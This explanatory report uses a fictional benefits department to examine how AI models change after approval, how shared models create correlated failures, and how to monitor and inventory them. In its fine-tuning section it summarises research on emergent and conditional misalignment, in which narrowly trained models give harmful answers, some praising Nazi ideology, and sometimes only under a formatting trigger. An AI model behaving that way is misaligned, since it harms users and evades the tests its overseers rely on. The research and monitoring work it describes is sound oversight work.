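Security companies also publish telemetry, the usage data their products collect automatically. Telemetry doesn't depend on people accurately remembering or admitting what they do, but it covers only the vendor's customers, who may have bought the product because they were already worried. It also tends to record that an employee opened a chatbot but not why. A request for help with a party invitation can look the same in the data as a question about which of two colleagues to dismiss, although only the second use needs an owner.

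Ordinary companies, which have no supervisor, often have to answer for their models in court. American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left significant gaps in cover. Few people had used generative AI in 2021, so the starting number must have been small and the percentage is less alarming than it looks. The gaps in insurance could do more to change companies' behaviour, because a company that has to pay for its own mistakes has a good reason to find out who is responsible for its models before it is sued.

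## How does a model's behaviour change after approval, and who would notice?

A bank's validators, or an official who signs an impact assessment, can judge a model only on the cases they tried at the time. Five kinds of change can make that judgement out of date. All five could happen in the fictional benefits department, and different people control each one.

| What changes | Example | Who controls it | Who could observe it |
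|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A new benefit brings in letters unlike any the sorter has processed | Lawmakers and claimants | Bureau A, if it tracks what arrives |
| The provider's model | The provider replaces the version behind the chat service | The provider and, for Bureau C, the software vendor | The provider, or a bureau that repeats the same test |
| Fine-tuning | Bureau A retrains the sorter on newer letters | A's data team | A for sorting, B for fraud flags |
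| Instructions or tools | The chat service's managers limit summaries to 200 words | Whoever writes the instruction or connects the tool | Each party sees its own part; caseworkers see only the results |
| The use | Bureau B uses a letter sorter to look for fraud | The office that chooses the new use | That office, if it checks the results |

Bureau D's caseworkers would probably be the first to encounter the effects of a new model version or a new instruction, but they do not control either change and may never hear about it.

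### New inputs

The sorter's error rate can rise when claimants send in a different mix of cases, even if nobody changes the model. Banks often watch for such shifts with the population stability index, which compares the current mix of cases with the mix at approval. An analyst divides the cases into groups. For each group, she subtracts the old share from the new one, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of the results.

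| Subject of letter | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 60% | 40% | (0.40 − 0.60) × ln(0.40 ÷ 0.60) = 0.08 |
| Change of address | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Appeals | 10% | 30% | (0.30 − 0.10) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.10) = 0.22 |
| Total | | | 0.30 |

By a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 should be investigated, so Bureau A should find out why appeals have tripled. The index takes little work to calculate because nobody has to check whether letters went to the right team. For the same reason, it can't show whether errors have increased. If the sorter is good at appeals, it may now be making fewer mistakes. If Bureau A took the subjects from the sorter's own output, a high index could mean that the sorter has started mislabelling letters.

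The index can also stay at zero while the sorter gets much worse. Suppose the department moves responsibility for change-of-address letters to another team. The letters look the same as before, but the sorter sends them all to the old team. Somebody who knows about the reorganisation has to realise that it affects the sorter.

Small samples cause false alarms. With ten groups and 100 cases in each period, the index would average about 0.18 even if nothing had changed.

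### When the provider changes the model

Office software usually reaches a foundation model by sending requests to an address called an endpoint. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update the model, its safety policies and the infrastructure it runs on without changing this address. A hosted model's behaviour may therefore change before developers can test the new version, as they normally could with an ordinary software component.

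The IT department's usual measurements won't reveal a change in the model's behaviour. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint can look healthy by measures such as uptime and speed while the model behind it has changed. They also found that the same model could be much more stable at one hosting company than at another, so a model's name doesn't fully determine how it will behave.

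Outsiders can detect many of these changes cheaply. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent each endpoint a very short prompt, such as the letter "x", and requested a single token (a word or part of a word) along with the probabilities the model assigned to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages from different times. They then shuffled the readings at random to see how often chance would produce an equally large difference.

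The researchers found 37 suspected changes at seven providers. The hosting company Fireworks had about 2.2 per endpoint per year, and Chutes, another host, had 0.8. Some of the changes may have been harmless, because the method doesn't distinguish a new model from new hardware. In tests on small models, the method was sensitive enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

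Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many providers, returned the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need them and tests it on 131 endpoints.

Cost is therefore a poor excuse for not monitoring an endpoint, though lack of access is a better one. The office that runs the department's chat service could set up such a check in an afternoon, but Bureau C has only its vendor's case software and may have no way to send the letter "x" to the model inside it. An alarm would also show only that something had changed, and someone would still have to find out whether summaries had become worse. *Test Before You Deploy* argues that the organisation using the model should run tests based on its own work, since a provider can't anticipate what every customer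 needs.

### What fine-tuning can change by accident

When an office fine-tunes a model to improve one skill, the training can affect others. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning could make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that this can happen with small amounts of training data, even if the data are harmless.

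In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning. The trained model then gave harmful or otherwise unacceptable answers to 20% of a set of questions that mostly had nothing to do with code, while the original model gave none. Some of the answers praised Nazi ideology or recommended violence. The researchers call this effect, first reported in 2025, emergent misalignment.

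The researchers also trained some models on secure code and others on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for, perhaps for a class. Neither group behaved similarly on the same questions, so the researchers suspected that the apparent intent behind the training answers matters as well as their content.

The 20% figure overstates how common the effect is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original researchers picked those eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open models, training each one twice and testing it with 240 prompts. Only two models showed the effect both times. Both had more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and larger models were generally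 more susceptible.

In November 2026, Domingues and colleagues reported results for eight open models and 13 training sets, which covered bad advice and other faults as well as insecure code. They scored the shift in each model's behaviour from 0, for no change, to 1, for the worst possible. The models' averages ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relationship to size, and a model with only 14 billion parameters scored highest. Part of its score may reflect lost ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The lowest score may be partly due to the training method, which left much of that model untouched.

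An office therefore can't assume that a small model is safe to fine-tune, or rely on the usual short test. In the same experiments, models trained on insecure code averaged no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, but a longer test showed that their answers had become more discriminatory.

Researchers disagree about whether stopping training early avoids the problem. Betley and colleagues doubted it because, in the model they followed most closely, coding skill and harmful answers didn't develop at clearly separate stages. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven training runs that produced the problem, they could stop before it appeared and keep at least 90% of the new skill. Their evidence covers more models, so early stopping is probably worth trying. But they counted a model as safe if they found no statistically significant deterioration, and their test could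 have missed a small one.

Retraining is an equally uncertain fix. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one model on risky financial advice and then on sound advice. About 40 sound examples seemed to stop its harmful answers and even to protect it against more bad training. But the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid improvement largely disappeared, and more bad training brought the harmful answers back.

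A model can also pass a general test and fail in circumstances that resemble its training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 22.3% when it was told to format its answers as Python code. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the effect. Training data can also pass a safety screen and still cause harm, as Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*.

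Most of these experiments used deliberately bad data, unlike Bureau A's old letters. A's sorter also outputs only a team name, so a hostile opinion could hardly appear there. Bureau B has more to worry about, because if it asks the same fine-tuned version to write a reason for each fraud flag, the text could show side effects that A had no reason to test for.

### Layers of instructions

A model's behaviour can change without retraining if someone edits its system prompt, the standing instructions that software gives the model along with each user's message. The provider, a software vendor and the department may each write some of these instructions. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) note in *Position is Power* that each party often sees only its own instructions, and the user usually sees none of them.

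One study tested whether information about the user has a different effect in a system prompt than in the user's own message. It covered six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and 50 demographic groups, such as Christians, socialists and people with a physical disability. For example, the system prompt might identify the user as a socialist, or the user might write "I am a socialist". The model then described each of the 50 groups, and another program scored how negative each description was.

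For each group described, the researchers measured the gap between the most and least negative descriptions that different users received. In five of the six models, the average gap was larger when the information was in the system prompt. The difference was greatest, at 0.335, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The paper says at one point that all the models showed this pattern, but its results for GPT-4o-mini show a difference of −0.003, which is practically zero.

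The researchers also wrote 40 scenarios, including one about organ transplants, in which a model had to rank four cases by priority. In five of the six models, system prompts changed the order more than user messages did, compared with rankings made without any information about the user.

The comparison is flawed because the system prompt also told the model to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", while the user's message only stated the identity. Some of the effect may come from that extra instruction. The models also date from 2024. Even so, the experiment shows how much a sentence the user can't see may change an answer, including the order in which people get help.

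In the benefits department, the chat service's managers might add "the user is a fraud investigator" to its system prompt to help one team. If they accidentally applied the change to everyone, a caseworker handling appeals might get summaries that cast more suspicion on claimants, and would have no way of finding out why. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The company blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update.

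Changes to an agent's tools can also change its behaviour. Suppose the IT department installs a stricter email filter that blocks some of the reminders from Bureau E's agent. The agent waits fourteen days, receives no reply and closes the cases of people who never heard from it. Its model and instructions haven't changed. The IT staff can see the blocked messages but don't know about the agent, and E's staff see only that more claimants have stopped replying.

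### New uses and new populations

Repurposing is the only change whose results can usually be checked by the office that makes it. Some of the best evidence on whether organisations do check comes from hospitals. A hospital that buys a model to predict illness often uses it on patients unlike those in the model's training data.

The best-known case is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells software for patient records, supplied the model to many US hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested it on about 38,500 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who didn't, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 50%, and Epic had reported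 between 76% and 83%. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it produced alerts for 18% of all stays.

The model may never have worked better in Michigan, so this doesn't prove that it had drifted. A hospital could have used it for years without knowing that it performed poorly, because staff notice false alarms more easily than patients the model failed to flag.

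Epic revised the model in 2022 and began recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it, according to the health news site STAT. This training should make the model fit local patients better. It also gives each hospital its own version, so a hospital in Texas would learn less from a good result in Michigan than it used to. Each hospital then needs people who can test its own version.

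More hospitals are testing their models, but many still aren't. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that, among hospitals using machine learning in their records software, the share that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that had evaluated them for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% of these hospitals evaluated and monitored their models after putting them into use.

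These figures come from hospitals' own answers, and the tests they reported may not have used their own patients' data. The survey behind *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* covered evaluations on data from the hospital "or health system", so a small rural hospital could count a test on data from patients at a large city hospital with the same owner.

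Many hospitals still buy models from their records vendor. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals in 2025. Of those using predictive AI, 74% had models from the company that supplied their records software, and 55% had developed some themselves. Larger hospitals and those with healthy finances were more likely to develop their own. The hospitals that depend most on a vendor's tests may therefore have the fewest people to repeat them.

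### How many cases would someone have to check?

Suppose each of the five bureaus checks 300 of its cases a month against the right answer, and a new version of the shared model raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. Each bureau would then find an average of twelve errors a month instead of six. Chance alone can easily turn six errors into nine or ten, so the rise is weaker evidence of a change in the model than it looks.

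Statisticians usually design a test to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of cases to check in each period is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old error rate and p₂ the new one. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 2% and 4%, the answer is 7.84 × 0.058 ÷ 0.0004, or about 1,140 cases before the change and another 1,140 after it. One bureau would need almost four months to check that many after the change. A longer earlier record reduces the number of new cases needed, but even if the bureau knew for certain that its old rate was 2%, it would still need about 480.

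The five bureaus together check 1,500 cases a month, which is enough. The next table uses the same approximation to compare one month before a change with one month after it.

| Error rate rises from 2% to 4% in | Whose cases are compared | Expected errors, before and after | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five bureaus | One bureau's 300 | 6 and 12 | 30% |
| All five bureaus | All 1,500 | 30 and 60 | 90% |
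| Bureau B only | B's 300 | 6 and 12 | 30% |
| Bureau B only | All 1,500 | 30 and 36 | 11% |
| Bureaus C, D and E | All 1,500 | 30 and 48 | 54% |
| Bureaus C, D and E | Those three bureaus' 900 | 18 and 36 | 70% |

Pooling the bureaus' cases works when the shared model has changed for all of them, because every bureau's cases then contain evidence of the same fault. The extra cases reduce the effect of chance without diluting the increase caused by the fault.

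If only Bureau B gets worse, perhaps because fraudsters have changed their methods, the other 1,200 cases make the change harder to detect. The department's overall error rate rises from 2% to 2.4%, and detecting that rise would take about 21,000 cases in each period. Pooling can hide a change completely if an update improves A's sorting and worsens B's fraud flags by the same amount, because the overall rate stays at 2%.

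The department should therefore look at the figures both combined and by bureau. Separate checks have drawbacks too. If five bureaus each run a monthly test at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance of at least one false alarm in a month when nothing has changed. If performance really does get worse in all five, probably only one or two will notice, and each may take it for a local problem unless somebody compares their results.

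The last two rows of the table show how a good inventory helps. A provider's update might reach C, D and E while A and B stay on an older fine-tuned version. Someone who knew this could pool only those three bureaus and raise the chance of detection from 54% to 70%. The department's purpose-based inventory wouldn't show which three to choose.

All of this assumes that the bureaus check cases at random and agree on what counts as an error. A misrouted letter is easy to recognise, but it may take a year to find out whether a fraud flag was wrong. Bureau A might not check any letters, since federal rules require monitoring only for high-impact uses, and nobody in Bureau E is responsible for checking the agent. Without those two bureaus, the pool shrinks to 900 cases.

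A fixed set of old cases is a much more efficient way to check a provider's update. The office runs the same cases through both versions and counts the answers that change from right to wrong. If 2% do and none improve, the office should expect about eight new errors in 400 cases. Six would be statistically significant at the 5% level, and the office would have roughly an 80% chance of finding at least that many. It could run this test before the update affected any claimant. Real updates usually correct some errors as well, and a language model may answer the same question differently on different days, so a careful office would use more cases and run each one several times.

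A fixed set of old cases also helps to locate the cause, which can be difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI supply chains lack the modular structure that would let people isolate a fault, and that different sources can produce the same output. If the old cases now get different answers, somebody has probably changed the model, its instructions or its tools. If they get the same answers but errors on new cases are rising, the inputs or the department's own rules have probably changed. Bureau A could make this comparison itself, and Bureau C could make it by running old cases through its vendor's software.

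## What happens when many offices depend on the same model?

Bureau A can rerun a fixed set of old cases to check whether its model has changed, but it can't learn from this whether four other bureaus are about to have the same problem. The five bureaus have a shared dependency, meaning that their systems rely on the same underlying model or provider. Sharing is cheaper and lets offices learn from each other's mistakes, but it also makes them more likely to all fail in the same week.

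### How often would all five bureaus fail together?

Suppose each of five bureaus has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a given month, such as an outage or a batch of badly wrong output. If the causes are entirely separate, the chance of all five failing in the same month is 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion.

Now suppose half of each bureau's risk comes from the shared model. Each month, the model has a 1% chance of failing, and when it fails, so do all five bureaus. Each bureau also has about a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons, such as a badly edited prompt. An individual bureau still fails in 2% of months.

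| Bureaus failing in a month | Separate causes | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 94.1% |
| One | 9.2% | 4.8% |
| Two to four | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| All five | 0.0000003% | 1.0% |
| Average number of failures | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The average stays at one failure every ten months, and months with no failure become slightly more common. But the department can now expect all five bureaus to fail together about once every eight years, instead of once every 26 million. The 26-million-year figure is too optimistic, because five bureaus with different models would still share a network and a budget. Even so, the shared model adds a large risk that the average doesn't show.

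An official who sees only Bureau B's records can't detect this risk, because B fails about once every four years whether or not the bureaus' failures share a cause. She would have to compare failure dates with the other bureaus. If the causes are separate, a failure in B doesn't change the chance of failure in the others. If half the risk is shared, there is a 50% chance that the other four have failed too, so she should ring Bureau A first. If A rings first to report a failure, she should raise her estimate of B's own risk that month from 2% to about 50%.

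Backup plans have the same weakness. Each bureau might reasonably plan to borrow staff from another during an outage, but the plan fails when all five need to borrow at once. Each head could also accept a 2% risk for her own bureau while nobody has accepted the 1% risk of losing all five. Bank regulators ask banks to consider this kind of aggregate risk, whereas a federal impact assessment covers one use at a time.

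### A better algorithm can produce worse hires

When many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's crop if every farmer grows the same plant. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that algorithmic monoculture can do harm even in ordinary conditions, without an unusual event comparable to a crop disease.

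In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates with its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or buy an algorithm that gives every customer the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters.

A small example shows what can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 points to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard model of imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Here the factor is 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the algorithm, so the algorithm puts the best candidate first about 60% of the time, compared with 57% for the recruiters. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

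| This firm uses | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. So both adopt it and average 1.236 points, less than the 1.241 they would average if both relied on recruiters.

The loss comes from the firm that chooses second. If it shares the first firm's ranking, it has to take the next candidate on that list, whereas its own ranking would give it a new assessment of everyone who is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces this loss when firms share it, provided two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the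 second choice on that list. Second, a firm choosing second must do better when its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

The loss in the example is only about half a percent, so the theorem is a weak reason to worry about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

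The theorem doesn't apply directly to the benefits department's bureaus, because they don't compete for claimants, but a fresh opinion is still valuable there. Suppose Bureau C's software leaves a medical report out of its summary of a claimant's file, and C refuses the claim. The claimant appeals, and a caseworker in Bureau D summarises the file with the same model. The model may well leave out the report again, and the appeal would then be much less of a second look than the claimant thinks.

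### When every system fails the same person

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures how often different systems fail the same people. It divides the number of people whom every system fails by the number expected if each system's failures fell on people at random. If two systems each fail 10% of people, the expected share failed by both is 1%. If the actual share is 3%, the measure is 3.

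The researchers first tested the effect of sharing training data. In one experiment, they used US census records to train three models to predict whether a person had a job, their income relative to the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. They trained all three on the same people's records in one version and each on a separate sample from the same source in the other. The models trained on the same records generally failed more of the same people, although there were exceptions.

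The two versions had almost identical error rates, so a department that checked only accuracy would have seen little difference. The effect was also stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so a department could compare error rates by race, find nothing alarming and still fail the same few people everywhere.

Sharing a foundation model had less predictable effects. In an experiment on detecting earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, models built on the same foundation model, CLIP, shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Among the models built on CLIP, those with only a simple classifier trained on top of an unchanged CLIP shared more failures than those in which CLIP was fully fine-tuned. In an experiment with a language model, failures also overlapped most when the underlying model was left unchanged.

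If this result holds for today's models, Bureaus C and D, which use the foundation model unmodified, would share more mistakes with each other than with Bureau A, which fine-tuned it. That is far from certain, because CLIP and the language model in the experiment are tiny by current standards.

Toups and Bommasani (2023) studied systems already in use in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Across eleven datasets of text, images and speech, they found a clear tendency for some users to get a wrong result from every available model. These users can't get a correct result by switching providers.

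### Would a different model make different mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so giving the bureaus different models would help less than one might hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got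 wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

In one simulation, employers all wanted to fill the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants according to a randomly chosen language model. Even with 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the employers had picked applicants at random. Applicants therefore had far fewer than 20 separate chances, even though the employers could use different models. Some of those who got no interview were presumably unsuited to the job, so the simulation doesn't show that a fifth of applicants were treated unfairly.

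Jo, Garg and Raghavan object in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) that such comparisons ignore how hard the questions are. Two people who have never met are both likely to fail the hardest questions in an exam. When the researchers allowed for difficulty, the excess agreement between models mostly shrank sharply, and in some cases became slightly negative.

In a second experiment, which complicates their first, Jo and colleagues found that how correlated models seem can depend on which other models are analysed with them. OpenAI's models hardly seemed correlated when analysed alone, but did once the researchers added other companies' models. Researchers usually judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, and adjust for that difficulty when they measure correlation. If all the models are alike, a mistake they share makes the question look difficult, and the adjustment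 hides the similarity researchers are trying to measure. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether difficult questions or similar models explained the shared mistakes in the data they used.

The dispute over why models fail on the same cases matters less than it seems for a department choosing a backup model. If neither model can read a handwritten appeal, the claimant has the same problem whether that is because the models are alike or because the handwriting is poor.

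Asking many models and taking a vote has similar limits. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

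Even knowing how often each pair of models fails together isn't enough to predict how often all of them will fail together. Consider two groups of three models, with each model answering four questions.

| Question | Who is wrong in the first group | Who is wrong in the second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y and Z | Nobody |
| 2 | X | X and Y |
| 3 | Y | X and Z |
| 4 | Z | Y and Z |

In both groups, each model gets two questions wrong and each pair shares exactly one mistake. Comparing pairs would show no difference between the groups, yet the first group has a question that every model gets wrong and the second doesn't.

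Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found signs of this problem in real models. He gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, whereas the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a wrong answer key would also look like a universal failure. Still, an official who estimated the risk from pairs of models would probably have underestimated it.

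Choosing a model from a different family, or line of related models, gives only modest protection against errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge whether claims were true. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of the false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another way of reading the models' judgements, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

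Models may also be growing more alike. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compares the passages that models and people highlight in 120 web documents. On its agreement scale, two models from 2024 scored 0.056 and two from 2026 scored 0.178, compared with about 0.041 for two human readers. Highlighting has no wrong answers, so this is evidence of similar taste rather than shared errors.

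A second provider is much more useful against other kinds of failure. If the first provider has an outage, releases a bad update or loses its government contract, a model from another company will probably still work. The department therefore needs to decide what it wants the second model for. If it wants a check on difficult appeals, the second model may repeat the first one's mistakes, and having a person read the file would be safer.

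### How concentrated is the supply?

The federal AI inventory is a poor measure of how many offices depend on one product. GovExec found 102 Copilot uses, less than 3% of all entries, but this count leaves out the commercial software that OMB lets agencies report in bulk, so it probably understates the dependence by a wide margin.

The count of 102 leaves out uses that small agencies report in bulk lists. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists Microsoft 365 Copilot for summarising meetings, sorting incoming email and drafting documents. The agency reports no AI uses beyond such commercial products, so it could depend heavily on Copilot without adding to the 102. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission, which settles disputes over workplace safety citations, lists Microsoft 365 apps for both improving written text and AI help in word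 processors in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025). Both agencies estimate the number of licences or users only as between 1 and 100.

The 102 Copilot uses could also run on several models, and a product with a different name could run on one of those models. An inventory of product names can therefore overstate or hide a shared dependency.

Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain gives a wider view, although it counts relationships between organisations in public documents, not the use of particular models. The best-connected tenth of companies account for 80% of the recorded relationships and 85% of those involving models. US federal agencies and the military are near the downstream end of the network and receive much more than they supply.

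These percentages may exaggerate the concentration. The researchers started their searches from large model providers, so those companies and their partners appear often. A press release about a small pilot also counts as much as a contract worth billions. But the researchers think weighting companies by revenue would probably make the market look even more concentrated.

Their data also show that one model can reach a buyer by several routes. They describe Microsoft as bringing OpenAI's models to its own users, IBM as renting them when clients need a larger model, and Google Cloud as distributing them too. A department that bought from Microsoft, IBM and Google to spread its risk could still depend on OpenAI through all three.

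Financial regulators are studying the same problem. In a letter to British ministers on 1 April, two deputy governors of the Bank of England, Breeden and Woods (2026), listed "concentration risks including from third-party model providers" among the subjects the AI Consortium is considering. The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority set up this group in May 2025 to hear from the industry. It is also considering whether AI could speed up contagion in financial markets, and the group planned to publish a report in 2026.

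### The case for sharing

A shared model needs one thorough set of general tests, whereas five separate models would need five sets and five teams that understood them. A correction to the shared model can reach every bureau at once. The bureaus can also pool their cases, which makes a common fault much easier to notice.

These advantages could outweigh the danger of a joint failure. Suppose better testing cuts the shared model's monthly risk from 1% to 0.2%, while each bureau's own risk stays at about 1%. The average number of failures falls from 0.10 a month to 0.06, and all five bureaus fail together about once every 42 years. Joint failures are still far more frequent than they would be with separate causes, but most departments would accept that in return for 40% fewer failures overall. A department that can't tolerate even one joint failure, because people would go without food or medicine,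 should keep a way of paying claimants that doesn't use the model.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend monoculture more generally in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, although Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 theorem on its dangers. They point out that if there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of missing out in either case. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the results depend directly on one ranking instead of on many rankings and the order in which firms hire.

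The first argument is much weaker for benefits. Hedden and Raghavan accept that more people succeed under a variety of algorithms if each firm hires everybody who scores above a fixed threshold, but reply that this assumes there are more jobs. A benefits office does use a fixed threshold, because the law sets one and everyone who meets it should be paid. A mistake in a shared model could therefore exclude an eligible person from several programmes without giving anyone else her place.

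Their second argument is stronger for a government department than for a labour market. An auditor can examine one model much more easily than five, and the department can order every bureau to adopt a correction. But this works only if someone looks for faults and someone knows which bureaus need the correction.

Sharing a model also gets harder to stop. Hopkins and colleagues note that applications built around one model's peculiarities can be expensive to move to another. Bureau A would have to repeat its fine-tuning, and the maintainers of the other systems would have to retest their prompts and thresholds. A contract with a second provider is therefore only a partial backup until each bureau has tried running its work on the other model.

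### Finding every use of one version

When a provider announces a fault, the department needs to find the offices that use the faulty version. It can use a dependency graph, a set of records joined by links that each mean "depends on". For the five bureaus, the graph might contain these chains, with one link between each column and the next.

| Use | Product | Model | Foundation model version |
|---|---|---|---|
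| A: sorting letters | Mailroom software | A's fine-tuned model | 3 |
| B: flagging fraud | Fraud tool | A's fine-tuned model | 3 |
| C: summarising cases | Case software | Foundation model | 4 |
| D: answering staff questions | Chat service | Foundation model | 4 |
| E: chasing documents | Automated agent | Foundation model | 4 |

An official reads Bureau C's row from left to right to find out what it depends on. If version 4 has a fault, she searches in the other direction, from version 4 to the products that run it and then to every use of those products, which she finds in C, D and E. If version 3 has a fault, she finds A's fine-tuned model and then its users, A and B, even though B has never dealt with the provider. The Department of Defense needed this kind of reverse search in 2026, when it had to find where it used Anthropic's models.

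The search produces a list of places to test, since A's fine-tuning may have removed the fault or made it worse. It should also cover teams that rely on A's output. If another team reads A's urgency scores from a shared log, the fault may affect that team too, but the graph will include it only if somebody has recorded the connection.

An AI bill of materials is meant to provide part of this information. It lists the components of an AI system, such as its models, their versions and their training data, ideally in a form that software can search. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for listing software components, now have fields for AI models. Bureau C could require such a list from its vendor and learn for the first time which foundation model its case software uses.

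The vendor can't supply the whole chain because it doesn't know what staff use the product for, so Bureau C would have to record the first link itself. The vendor's list may also go out of date as soon as the provider updates a hosted model, so the contract should require a new list whenever a component changes.

### How complete would the records have to be?

Each chain in the table has three links. If people record each link correctly 90% of the time, and the omissions are unrelated, all three will be correct about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A reverse search would then find about 29 of 40 affected uses. To find 95% of them, people would need to record each link correctly more than 98% of the time. If vendors disclose the model only half the time, and the other two links stay at 90%, the search would find about 40% of the uses.

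Omissions in the department's records are probably related. If 50 offices use the same case software and its vendor never says which model it contains, that one missing link in the records hides all 50 uses. The department could have excellent records on average and still miss most of the offices affected by a particular fault, so it should first check the links that many uses share.

There seems to be little public evidence on how accurate AI bills of materials are in practice. The best available figure for a related kind of record comes from Cen and colleagues, who used a language model to extract relationships from public documents and checked a random sample of 50 by hand. They confirmed every detail of 45, found that one had the wrong status, and could not check the other four, mostly because of problems such as missing web pages.

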